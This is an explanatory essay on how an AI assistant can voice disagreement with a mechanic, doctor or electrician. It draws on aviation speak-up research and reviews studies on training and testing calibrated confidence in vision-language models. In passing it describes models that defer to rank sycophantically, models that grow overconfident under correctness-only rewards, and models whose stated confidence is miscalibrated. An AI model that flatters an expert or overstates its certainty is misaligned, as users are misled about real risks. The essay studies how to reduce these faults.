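The two-challenge rule governs how long to persist with a concern. According to AHRQ's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, human-factors experts developed it for airline crews. Someone whose concern gets no response must voice it at least twice and, if the outcome is still unacceptable, take a stronger step such as going to a supervisor. The person being challenged must acknowledge the concern. AHRQ recommends keeping the rule for situations with a high risk of harm and says patients and their families can use it too.

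Research on pilots supports some of this advice. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* reports on four studies for NASA. In one, 157 American pilots read about eight errors by a colleague and wrote down what they would say. Captains mostly gave commands, such as "Turn 30° right". First officers mostly hinted, even when the risk was high. One example, about a storm on the radar, was "That return at 25 miles looks mean".

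In another of the studies, 63 pilots rated examples of each wording. They judged commands less effective than statements of shared obligation, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now", and rated any request higher when it came with a statement of the problem or the goal. The ratings are opinions about written examples, and the study did not measure what captains did. The researchers later defended hints in a letter to the Los Angeles Times (1999), arguing that "You are 15 knots too slow" is often enough. That hint contains a measurement, which makes it much harder to misunderstand than a remark that a storm "looks mean".

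Speaking up often fails because nobody acts on it. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analyzed cockpit recordings from 172 accidents and found that the crew had raised a safety concern in all but two. This shows that voicing a concern isn't sufficient, though a sample containing only accidents can't show how many crashes such warnings have prevented. Crew training seemed to improve both speaking and listening over the decades, but only in cultures where people are less accepting of differences in rank.

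Hospital programs meant to help staff speak up, or feel safe doing so, have had mixed results. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) covered 14 of them. In simulated operations, one course for anesthesiologists improved how they challenged colleagues, while a similar course produced no significant change.

None of this research involved an AI. People stay silent partly because they fear for their careers. That doesn't apply to an assistant, but models can also defer to rank, as GPT-4o did with a supposed chief of medicine. An assistant can state the problem and the action together, as the pilots preferred. It can also follow the rule of repeating a serious warning once and then taking a stronger step. It usually has no supervisor to call, so that step would be to tell the user to leave, switch something off or call the emergency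 services.

The two-challenge rule applies only while the concern remains unanswered. If the mechanic turns the camera and shows two stands behind the wheel, the assistant should drop the matter. When little is at stake, as with a noisy dishwasher, one clear statement is enough.

### Three sample replies

The probabilities in these replies are invented.

The first case is a cheap repair. A user sends a photo of a dishwasher with water standing in the bottom and says that a technician wants to replace the drain pump. The assistant thinks that a blockage is slightly more likely. A poor reply would be:

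> Dishwashers can fail to drain for many reasons, including a clogged filter, a kinked hose or a faulty pump. Your technician is trained, so I'd recommend following her advice. I can make mistakes.

Every sentence is true or harmless, but the reply hides the disagreement. The user can't tell that the assistant suspects a blockage, or that he could check for one himself before paying for a pump. A better reply would be:

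> I'm not sure you need a new pump yet. There's food around the filter in your photo, and I'd put the chance of a simple blockage at about 55%. I can't see inside the hose or hear the pump, and your technician may have checked both. You could ask her whether she has cleared the filter and tested the pump. If she hasn't, I'd start by switching off the power and cleaning the filter, which takes about five minutes. I wouldn't run the machine again until it drains.

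If the technician has already tested the pump and found it dead, the user has no more reason to hesitate.

In the second case, a doctor has examined a woman who fell on her hand and has diagnosed a sprained wrist. The woman sends the assistant a photo that shows swelling near the base of her thumb. The assistant sees a 20% chance of a fracture in the scaphoid, a small bone on that side of the wrist. A poor reply would be:

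> Your doctor has missed a fracture. Swelling at the base of the thumb is a classic sign of a broken scaphoid, which can lose its blood supply and never heal. I would demand an X-ray today and consider finding a new doctor.

This reply presents a 20% chance as a fact and ignores everything the doctor learned by pressing on the wrist. The medical detail makes it more persuasive without making the fracture any more likely. If the woman takes the advice about finding a new doctor, she may also lose someone who would have ordered the X-ray if asked. The assistant could say:

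> I'd put the chance of a small fracture at about 20%, so your doctor is probably right that it's a sprain. But the swelling in your photo is close to a bone where a fracture is easy to miss. I can't feel where it hurts, and she may have ruled this out by pressing there, so it's worth asking her, "Was the base of my thumb tender, and would an X-ray change what we do?" Until you hear back, I'd wear the splint she gave you and avoid lifting anything with that hand. If your fingers turn numb, cold or pale, you need help straight away.

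The woman can read the question aloud or send it as a message. The question contains no accusation, which makes it easy for the doctor to change her mind.

The third case is a hazard on a live video call. An electrician is about to disconnect an oven and says that she has switched off the breaker. The assistant can see that the oven's clock is still lit. A poor reply would be:

> The oven may still have power, but I can't be certain from this video.

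Here the assistant speaks 18 words, which take about seven seconds, before it mentions the danger. By then the electrician may have touched a live wire. The opening would be reasonable in a written answer about a dishwasher, but now the assistant needs to say:

> Stop. Don't touch the wires. The oven clock is still lit.

Once her hands are clear of the wires, the assistant can add that the wrong breaker may be off and ask her to test the wires for voltage. If she carries on, it should repeat the warning once, more bluntly, then tell the user to switch off the main breaker and not to touch her.

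This reply opens with a command, although the pilots in Fischer's study preferred "we need to". They were rating responses to problems such as a storm 25 miles ahead, which leaves time for a full sentence. The reply does name the problem, as the pilots also preferred, and the electrician can verify it with a glance at the clock. The reply gives no probability because the electrician should do the same thing whether the chance of a live wire is 50% or 90%.

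### When the expert can hear

Experts often learn what the assistant said. In Sichuan, about 81% of the chatbot users who answered the survey said they had told their doctor about it. When the assistant is on speakerphone, the expert hears it at the same time as her customer.

*Trade-offs between voice and silence*, a study of how cancer-care staff decide whether to raise a safety concern, found that the decision was exceptionally difficult when patients or relatives were present. Many staff used questions, gestures or other signals to point out the problem, and colleagues sometimes missed these signals. An assistant that disagrees with a plumber in front of her customer risks embarrassing her, and she may then defend a diagnosis she would otherwise have checked.

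Unless there is immediate danger, the assistant should begin by asking the expert a real, specific question about her findings, such as "Was the filter clear when you looked?" Her answer gives the assistant a firsthand account and may end the disagreement in a few seconds. A vague question like "Are you sure about the pump?" invites only a yes.

The assistant then has to respond to what it hears. *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) found that effective listeners act on a concern or try to work out what it means, while ineffective ones dismiss it or give it only token attention. If the plumber says the filter was clean, an assistant that replies "Good point, but it's probably a blockage" has given her only token attention. It should say that a clean filter makes a blockage less likely, give its new estimate, and ask about the hose only if that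 still matters.

An assistant should hold back some comments when the expert can hear them. It may have given a plumber's opinion less weight because she earns more if the user buys a new pump, but saying so in front of her would insult her and tell the user nothing that testing the pump wouldn't. The assistant can suggest getting another quote, and discuss her incentives later if the user asks. Because an assistant often can't tell who is in the room or who will read the chat, it is safest to word every reply as if the expert will see it.

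### Undermining the expert, or hiding the disagreement

Some people say that an assistant should never contradict a professional who has examined the patient or the machine. An assistant that is 80% accurate can be wrong in most of its disagreements with a good expert, as the odds calculation showed. Patients in Sichuan became less willing to comply after getting access to a chatbot, although it wasn't arguing with their doctors. A driver who distrusts his mechanic may also refuse the test that would have found the fault, as the owner of the truck with the camshaft sensor did.

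These are good reasons for an assistant to be modest, but they don't justify silence. Compliance is useful only when the expert is right. Chen and colleagues point out that a less obedient patient may avoid an unnecessary treatment or miss a useful one, and they don't estimate which happened more often. Doctors whose patients had access to the chatbot were more likely to say that patients described their symptoms clearly, though the difference may be due to chance. If an assistant always agreed with the professional, its agreement would also be useless, because the user couldn't distinguish it from a real second opinion.

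The objection does apply to trivial disagreements. If the assistant gives its own diagnosis a 3% chance and no test is worth running, it should tell the user only that the expert is almost certainly right. Mentioning the 3% chance would make the user doubt the expert for no benefit.

Other people worry that so much care will hide important disagreements. A patient who reads "Your doctor is probably right" may not read any further, and in Jenkins and colleagues' experiment people gave the most weight to whatever came first. The reply about the wrist therefore begins with the 20% chance of a fracture and mentions the sprain second. If it began with the sprain and then said "it's possible" instead of giving the number for a fracture, the woman might never ask about an X-ray.

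An assistant can say how sure it is without hedging. The woman can judge how much to worry and what to do from "About 20%, and an X-ray would help settle it", but not from "It could be a number of things". None of these studies tested a complete message of this kind in a dispute with an expert on the spot. A developer could test one by showing users a reply, then asking them how likely they think each diagnosis is and what they would do next. If the assistant's estimate was 20% and most users think it was 60%, the wording has failed, even if every sentence was accurate.

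## Training a model to state the right confidence

Even a carefully worded disagreement misleads the user if the confidence it states is wrong. Language models are rarely well calibrated without special training, and the usual way of training them to reason can make them more overconfident.

### Why rewarding correct answers teaches confident guessing

Developers often improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the simplest version, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0. Suppose a model's best guess about a rash in a blurry photo has a 40% chance of being right. Giving that guess gets a reward of 0.4 on average, while "I can't tell from this photo" gets 0, so the model learns to guess. The guess gets the same reward whether the model says it is 40% or 99% sure.

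Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was still 37 percentage points, as large as if it had stated 100% confidence every time. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy barely changed and the average gap grew from 40 points to 46.

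Human feedback can have a similar effect. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which reward models, trained to predict what people will prefer, tended to favor answers stated with high confidence.

### The Brier score

A developer can instead score the stated confidence. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

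In the earlier example of an independent expert, the assistant's diagnosis had a 41% chance of being right once the expert had contradicted it. If the assistant still states 80%, its average cost is:

0.41 × 0.04 + 0.59 × 0.64 ≈ 0.394

If it states 41%, the average cost is only 0.242, and no other number does better. When the true chance is *p* and the model states *q*, the average cost works out as:

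*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part depends only on how uncertain the case is, so the model can't reduce it by stating a different number. The second part is zero only when the model states the true probability. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

Some reasonable-looking scores aren't proper. If the penalty were the difference between confidence and outcome, without squaring, then for a diagnosis with a 41% chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.484 for stating 41% and 0.41 for stating 0%. The model would learn to exaggerate its doubt when a diagnosis is probably wrong and its certainty when it is probably right.

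The Brier score, where lower is better, also favors a model that can tell strong cases from weak ones. Suppose two models are both right 70% of the time. The first always states 70% confidence and scores 0.21 on average. The second states 90% in half of the cases and is right in 90% of them, and states 50% in the rest and is right in 50% of them, so it scores 0.17 on average. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is more useful to a driver deciding whether to pay for a test.

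Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, penalizes confident errors much more severely. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A wrong answer gets a penalty of 1.6 at 80% confidence, 4.6 at 99%, and infinity at 100%, so developers have to cap the model's confidence just below 100%.

### Training on the stated confidence

Damani and colleagues keep the reward for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score. A model that states its true probability of being correct, *p*, then gets an average reward of *p*², so it does best by choosing the most likely answer and stating that answer's true probability. In the dispute with the expert, the model's own diagnosis, at 41%, would get an average reward of 0.17, and the expert's, at 59%, would get 0.35.

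Training has to keep the reward for correctness, because with the Brier score alone a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer at 0% confidence. Combining the correctness reward with a logarithmic score doesn't reliably solve the problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, would earn about −0.19 on average, less than the zero for an absurd answer at 0%.

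Part of the training data resembled a partial view. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third had only one of them, and the rest had neither. The model therefore had to learn that its chance of being right depends on what is missing. It also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Asking the model trained only on correctness to write such an analysis reduced its gap from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the Brier score had a gap of 9 points without the analysis and 3 with it.

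In *Rewarding Doubt*, the model gives an answer and then rates its confidence in it from 0 to 10. The answer stays fixed and training rewards only the rating, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues can use the logarithmic score without training the model to answer badly. Before training, Llama 3 8B mostly rated its confidence at 8 or more. Afterwards it used much more of the scale, and its accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

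*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without reinforcement learning. When a model is about to state a percentage, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner calculates the Brier score for every number, weights the scores by these probabilities, and adjusts the model to lower the total. If the model assigns a 70% probability to "80" and 30% to "40", and its answer is wrong, the total is 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.16, or about 0.50. Training took only 2,000 questions and four minutes on four graphics processors.

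The table compares the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, before and after each kind of training. For Damani and colleagues, "before" means the model trained only on correctness.

| Method | Questions like those in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 37 → 3 | 46 → 21 (six datasets) |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 35 → 2 | 45 → 11 (medical exams), 28 → 29 (common sense) |
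| Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 48 → 4 | 23 → 13 (four datasets) |

ConfTuner also found that training a model to state percentages somewhat improved how it expressed doubt in ordinary phrases, such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". In the same paper, a small trained model estimated the reliability of GPT-4o's answers better than GPT-4o did, with an average gap of 10 points instead of 16. A developer could therefore train a small model to supply the confidence for a larger one.

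### Training with pictures

A model that diagnoses from a photo can misread the photo or reason badly from a correct reading. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train models to describe the picture and state their confidence in the description, then reason towards an answer and state their confidence in the reasoning. A formula combines the two confidence levels into a number closer to the lower one. If the model is 90% confident in its description and 30% confident in its reasoning, the combined confidence is 45%, while an ordinary average would be 60%.

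Nobody had labeled which descriptions were correct, so the researchers estimated this from the model's behavior. They covered 80% of the picture and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. A small change suggested that the description came from general expectations rather than the picture. They also measured how undecided the model was between possible words. Asking for two ratings without training the visual one on these signals reduced the average gap only slightly, from 16.7 points with a single rating to 16.4.

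The full method cut the gap for the small model Qwen3-VL-4B from 42 points to 10 across 13 sets of questions, most of them about mathematics and diagrams. When the researchers removed the pictures from one set, the trained model's average confidence fell from 83% to 22%. Confidence fell less in the untrained model, from 93% to 70%, and in a model trained with Damani and colleagues' method, from 94% to 53%.

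The visual rating measures how well the model read the picture, not whether the picture shows enough for a diagnosis. A sharp photo of a crusted hose could justify a high visual rating even though the pump is out of frame, so an assistant would also have to learn how much the missing evidence matters.

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, come closer to teaching this with medical images. They gave the model each question with the real image and with a black one, and repeated both versions with different wrong options. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of correct answers became the target for its confidence. If the model was right nine times with the real image and four times with the black one, its confidence had to differ by 50 points between the two versions.

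The researchers trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, on 4,000 questions. The average gap fell from 45 points to 10 on a different dataset of medium difficulty, and from 66 to 18 on the hardest dataset. Without the part of the training that compares the versions, the model was much worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer could apply the same method to repairs by training on a photo of the whole engine and then on one that doesn't show the faulty part.

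### Correcting the confidence afterwards

A developer can also adjust a model's confidence scores without retraining it. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on questions about medical images and found that all were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger size didn't reduce the overconfidence. Qwen3-VL-32B had an average confidence of 95% but was right 65% of the time.

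The researchers then used Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past answers and replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy that the curve predicts. For midsized models that stated their confidence in words or numbers, this reduced the average gap from 42 points to 4 on open-ended questions and from 24 to 4 on questions with fixed options.

However, rescaling can't improve the ranking of the answers. If a model assigns 95% confidence to a wrong diagnosis and 90% to a right one, rescaling might lower these to 70% and 60%, but the wrong diagnosis would still rank higher. A user who had time to check only one would check the lower-ranked diagnosis and miss the error.

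A correction can change how answers rank by confidence only if it uses information that the stated confidence leaves out. Byun and colleagues add a score for signs of hallucination, or answers with no basis in the image. The model answers ten times from the original image and ten times from a slightly altered copy, and the score is high when the pattern of answers suggests that they don't depend on what the image shows. A formula then lowers the confidence of answers with high scores. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one from 64% to 75% on open-ended questions when confidence came from repeated sampling. The gains were inconsistent on questions with fixed options. Generating the 20 extra answers also takes time and money.

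A second model can also judge the first model's confidence. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) warned an image model that it would be punished for confident errors, recorded its answer and confidence, and then challenged the answer. A language model read the exchange and gave its own confidence estimate. For one medical model, LLaVA-Med, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 44 points to 26. But the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one rose only from 49% to 55%, where random guessing would give 50%. The language model received only text, so it could notice a weak defense of the answer but couldn't check the scan.

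Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, estimate confidence from a model's internal activity. They train the model for accuracy, freeze it, and then train small separate networks to use its activity just before and just after it answers to predict whether the answer is right. On a test of medical images, the networks' estimates ranked a right answer above a wrong one 95% of the time. The model's stated confidence did so only 54% of the time, so its internal activity contained information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

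They also replaced each image with a real one that called for a different answer to the same question. When this turned the model's answer from right to wrong, a good confidence estimate should have fallen. Counting ties as half, the internal estimate was higher for the original image in 78% of cases, while the stated confidence of a model trained with Damani and colleagues' method was higher in only 53%. That method had reduced the calibration gap on text questions, but the confidence it produced in this test hardly depended on the image.

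### Training for disagreement with an expert

None of these methods used an on-site expert's opinion in training. The design below combines parts that the researchers tested separately. It is inferred from their results and remains unproven.

The developer would start with finished cases in which something other than the expert's opinion established the fault, such as a repair that stopped the leak or a biopsy. The model would then see each case in several versions:

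| What the model receives | What it can learn |
|---|---|
| The photo, the pressure test and the repair history | What the full evidence supports |
| Only the photo | How much confidence to give up when the test is missing |
| The photo, and the verdict of a mechanic who tested the pump | What a well-founded verdict is worth |
| The photo, and the verdict of a mechanic who only looked | What a weaker verdict is worth |
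| The photo, and the mechanic's report of a drip from the pump | How to use a finding without counting the verdict twice |

Every version of a case would be scored against the same reference diagnosis, using the Brier score. Suppose the model gives a faulty hose an 80% chance, and then a mechanic tests the pump and says the pump is at fault. If the hose is at fault in 32% of such training cases, the model earns the best average score by stating 32%, so nobody would have to give it that figure.

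The training data must include information about how reliable each expert is likely to be. In the coolant example, the hose is at fault in 80 of the 250 cases in which a mechanic who tested the pump blames it, and in 240 of the 360 in which a mechanic who only looked blames it. If the training data don't show whether the mechanic tested the pump, the model will learn to put the probability that the hose is at fault at 52% every time. That is calibrated over all 610 cases, but it is 20 points too high when the mechanic tested the pump and 14 points too low when the mechanic only looked.

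In some of the training data, the expert must be right because of evidence the photo doesn't show. If another model plays the mechanic, it should work from the full file, including the pressure test, while the assistant gets only the photo. If both worked from the same photo, the mechanic's mistakes would mostly come from the photo, and the assistant would learn that mechanics add little to it. The data should also include cases where the photo points strongly to the hose but the mechanic is right about the pump, and cases where the mechanic had all the evidence and was wrong. Real opinions from repair records would be better than simulated ones, because real mechanics' mistakes aren't random and probably cluster in unusual faults.

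Disagreements may be a small part of any set of records, so a developer will want to include extra ones, but must not choose them by whether the assistant or the expert was right. In the example of the independent expert, the assistant was right in 120 of 290 disagreements. If the developer keeps all 170 of its mistakes but only 30 of its successes, because the mistakes seem more instructive, the model will learn that it is right 15% of the time when an expert disagrees, rather than the true 41%.

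The same data could teach a model to ignore mere insistence. In some conversations, the mechanic would repeat her verdict more firmly without checking anything new. If she does this equally often when she is right and when she is wrong, the model can only worsen its average score by changing its estimate in response. This training would complement the prompts developers already use against sycophancy.

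Training should also reward useful requests, which De Min and colleagues have shown to work for pictures that hide an object. Damani and colleagues' reward gives a natural way to score them. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the hose is at fault and a 40% chance that the pump is. Answering now gives an average reward of 0.36. If a photo of the pump would leave it 95% sure of one or the other, answering afterwards gives 0.90. If each request subtracts 0.05, asking for that photo still raises the average reward, but asking for a second photo of the same crust would add no information and lower the reward by 0.05. The model would have to learn which requests help from cases that supply the requested photo, and from some in which the user has nothing more to send.

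The harm from a mistake should affect what the assistant recommends, not the probability it states. A developer worried about missed blood clots might make the training penalty ten times as large when a clot is present. The model would then score best by stating 17% when the true chance is 2%. The patient would be alarmed by a false number, even though a 2% chance is already enough reason for an urgent examination.

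### How the training can go wrong

A model's stated confidence can collapse to a few values. Xie and colleagues found that models trained with calibration rewards on medical images often stated very high or very low confidence and little in between. Such confidence doesn't separate a diagnosis that is 60% likely to be right from one that is 85% likely, and an expert's disagreement matters most in that range. In Senoglu and colleagues' tests, some other methods produced confidence values clustered around the model's average accuracy, which kept the calibration gap small but made right and wrong answers hard to tell apart.

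Keeping a model from jumping to extreme confidence can introduce a new bias. For MedGemma, Senoglu and colleagues added a pull towards 50% with four times the weight of the Brier score. With those two terms alone, an answer that is certain to be right would score best with a stated confidence of 60%, so the combination is no longer a proper scoring rule. The comparison between versions counteracts some of this pull. Even so, on the easiest dataset the average gap grew from 15 points to 18, although the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one rose from 63% to 93%.

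The model may also become less accurate. Damani and colleagues trained a model on mathematics after showing it 500 worked examples of how to analyze its uncertainty. Its accuracy in other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. Senoglu and colleagues prevent such losses by penalizing the model for drifting from its original answers. Without this penalty, MedGemma's accuracy on one new dataset fell by 15 points. Leaving the answers alone is safer still, either by fixing them before the confidence training, as in *Rewarding Doubt*, or by freezing the model, as Xie and colleagues do. But a model trained this way only learns to doubt its first diagnosis, not to choose a better one after hearing from the expert.

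If most training cases lack the decisive evidence, the model may learn to hedge on everything, because it can score fairly well by staying near 50% whatever it sees. A user with a clear photo of a torn door seal would then get the same uncertain answer as one with a photo of a puddle. Including complete cases in the training data rewards the model for being confident when the evidence supports it. The models in *VL-Calibration* avoided this problem. On a set of questions that the researchers later stripped of their pictures, the trained Qwen3-VL-4B was right 75% of the time with the pictures still present and gave an average confidence of 83%, so it was still slightly overconfident.

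Deference is harder to detect, because it can look like good calibration. Suppose the experts in the training data are right 98% of the time and the assistant's own diagnoses 80% of the time, with independent errors and two possible answers. The assistant is then right in only about 8% of disagreements, so it will learn to give up its diagnosis almost whenever an expert objects. If a user's mechanic is right 70% of the time, the assistant's diagnosis still has a 63% chance of being right when she disagrees, but the assistant will understate that chance by 55 points. A test with experts as accurate as those in the training data would not reveal the problem. Training only on experts who are wrong, as a developer might do to reduce sycophancy, would make the assistant too confident in its diagnosis when an expert disagrees.

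Calibration often transfers poorly to new subjects, as the 21-point gap for Damani and colleagues' model shows. On unfamiliar questions, that model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Given the same photo in two conversations, an assistant with this problem might say it is 70% sure the hose is the cause in one and 70% sure the pump is the cause in the other.

On the hardest medical questions, where MedGemma was right less than a quarter of the time, Senoglu and colleagues' training greatly lowered the model's confidence, but that confidence still hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Lower confidence would still help an assistant give the expert's opinion more weight in fields where the assistant is weak, but it couldn't pick out the cases in which it should keep its own diagnosis despite the expert's disagreement.

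None of these studies trained or tested models on photos of engines, boilers or washing machines, so a developer should expect to correct the model's confidence scores again for each trade. This may not take much data. In Byun and colleagues' tests, their hallucination-based correction achieved most of its benefit with 10 to 25 labeled cases, and the results leveled off after 100 to 200. A repair company could collect that many finished jobs in a few weeks.

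Cases in which a mechanic has disagreed with the model should have their own confidence correction, because a single curve fitted to all jobs would correct the model's confidence only on average across agreements and disagreements.

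## Testing whether the confidence can be trusted

After training or correcting a model's confidence, a developer still has to check it on cases the model hasn't seen. Researchers mostly use three measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Calibration, ranking and coverage

Suppose an assistant diagnoses 20 cars, gets 12 of them right, and always states one of three levels of confidence:

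| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 70% | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The expected calibration error is the usual form of the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of answers. Here the gaps are 10, 20 and 25 points:

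(10 × 10 + 6 × 20 + 4 × 25) / 20 = 16 points

Ranking, which researchers call AUROC, is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Matching each of the 12 right diagnoses with each of the 8 wrong ones makes 96 pairs. The right diagnosis has higher confidence in 57 pairs and the same confidence in 28. Counting each tie as half gives 71 out of 96, or 74%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

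If the assistant answers only when its confidence reaches some threshold, coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. With a threshold of 90%, the assistant answers half of the cases, and 20% of those answers are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 70% raises coverage to 80% and the error rate to 31%. The best coverage for a user who can accept 20% errors is therefore 50%, and no threshold brings the error rate down to 10% for a user who needs that.

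Changing only the stated confidence, and none of the diagnoses, shows what each measure misses:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Ranking | Coverage at a 20% error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 16 points | 74% | 50% |
| Every number halved | 22 points | 74% | 50% |
| Always 60% | 0 points | 50% | 0% |

In the second row, a driver would hear "45%" about diagnoses that are right 80% of the time, and neither ranking nor coverage would reveal the problem. In the third row, the calibration is perfect, but the confidence doesn't help identify which eight diagnoses are wrong. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, so a poor score alone doesn't show which of them is poor.

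Calibration error also depends on how researchers group the answers. An overconfident model gives most of its answers a confidence near 100%, so if each group covers an equal range of confidence, some groups are nearly empty. Byun and colleagues measured an error of about 4 points after rescaling, but it was still 10 or 11 points when they put equal numbers of answers in each group.

Coverage can change abruptly. If one more of the ten diagnoses given at 90% had been wrong, coverage at the 20% limit would have dropped from 50% to zero.

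A confidence threshold that looks safe over all cases can be much riskier when the assistant disagrees with an on-site expert. Under such a threshold, the assistant keeps its own diagnosis if its confidence is high enough and otherwise adopts the expert's. One of the assistants in the earlier arithmetic gave half of its 1,000 diagnoses at 95% confidence and half at 65%, and was well calibrated at both levels. With a threshold of 95%, an ordinary test would show 50% coverage and 5% errors. But in the 290 cases where the independent expert disagreed, the assistant would keep about 93 of its diagnoses, and 23% of those would be wrong.

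### The brain MRI study

In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a threshold on stated confidence can pick out the answers worth trusting. They gave eight open-weight models 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans. Of these, 1,206 came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumor, and 2,682 from 100 healthy volunteers. For each slice, the models had to decide whether it showed a tumor or gross abnormality and give a confidence from 0 to 100.

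None of the models performed well, and their confidence didn't reflect that. MedGemma-4B, the only medical model, had an average stated confidence of 95% but missed 58% of the abnormal slices.

The researchers then tried every threshold on the patients' slices. Because they chose the thresholds after seeing which answers were right, the results are the best that any threshold could have achieved on this sample. At a 5% error limit, no threshold kept a single slice for any model. At 10%, Gemma-4-12B kept 24.4% of the slices and every other model kept at most 2.5%. At 20%, Qwen3.6-27B kept 57.8% and Gemma-4-12B kept 48.3%, while the other six kept less than 4% each. Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-4.6V-Flash reasoned at length before answering, but neither kept any slices at the 5% limit.

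InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B would have seemed among the safest models if they had been tested only on healthy volunteers. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% limit on the volunteers' slices without deferring at all, because it rarely reported a tumor in them, but it missed 58% of the patients' abnormal slices. Qwen2.5-VL-7B met the 20% limit in the same way and missed 96%.

### Why the link to correctness reversed

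Where the researchers could measure it, a model's confidence depended more on which answer it gave than on whether the answer was right. Gemma-4-12B stated about 97% whenever it reported a tumor and 90.5% whenever it didn't, with almost no difference between its right and wrong answers of either kind. Its accuracy, though, depended heavily on whose brain it was looking at:

| Slices from | "Tumor" answers that were right | "No tumor" answers that were right |
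|---|---|---|
| Patients | 83% | 44% |
| Healthy volunteers | 0% | 100% |

Higher confidence went with being right among patients but with being wrong among volunteers, because every "tumor" answer about a volunteer was wrong. This reversal appeared in all eight models, though for two of them the link between confidence and accuracy was close to zero among patients.

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues make this exact by splitting the covariance between confidence and correctness into two parts. One part comes from differences between the two answers:

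share of "tumor" answers × share of "no tumor" answers × difference in average confidence × difference in accuracy

For Gemma-4-12B, this is roughly 0.52 × 0.48 × 0.065 × 0.38, or +0.006, among patients. Among healthy volunteers, the difference in accuracy is −1, which gives about −0.016. The other part measures whether right answers get more confidence than wrong answers of the same kind. Only this part shows whether the model can detect its own errors. It is always zero among healthy volunteers, because their "tumor" answers are all wrong and their "no tumor" answers are all right.

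The split explains the average link, but a model can still have a useful group of very confident answers even when the second part is small. Gemma-4-12B seems to have had one, since some threshold kept a quarter of its slices at the 10% limit. At the 20% limit, however, accepting all of its "tumor" answers regardless of confidence would have kept 51.9% of the slices, more than the best threshold did. For MedGemma-4B, the same rule would have kept 35.2%, while no threshold kept any.

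The mix of cases matters even within one hospital. When the researchers reweighted the patients' slices so that 10% were abnormal instead of 70%, the share of Gemma-4-12B's "tumor" answers that were wrong rose from 17% to 81%. A repair assistant could have the same problem if it is always more confident when it names a broken part than when it finds nothing wrong. Its confidence would look informative in a garage, where most cars are broken, but its most confident answers would mostly be false alarms among users who send recordings of noisy engines that work fine.

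The study has several limitations. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, and each model saw a single slice, whereas a radiologist would look at the whole scan. The labels came from outlines that annotators had drawn using several kinds of scan, so an abnormality might not be visible in the slice the model saw. No expert had read each of the volunteers' slices. Wrong labels matter most at the strictest limit, 5%, because even a perfect reader could fail it if 6% of the labels were wrong. The researchers repeated the test on four of the models, using only large abnormalities and normal slices well away from any marked tissue. No threshold met the 5% limit in that test either, but at the 20% limit GLM-4.6V-Flash's coverage rose from 2.5% to 56%.

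An earlier audit of six of these models, *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026), shows why a single safety score would be a mistake. Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate on multiple-choice questions and declined most often when the image wasn't of a brain. But it was also among the most overconfident in its errors and the most likely to describe findings that weren't there.

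### Results for larger models

The evidence on commercial models is patchier and conflicting. On chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* (2026) found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 41 points for GPT-5.1 and 11 for Gemini 3 Flash. On brain images, *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat was well calibrated. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the smallest calibration error in that benchmark, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was newer and more accurate, so greater accuracy doesn't seem to guarantee better calibration.

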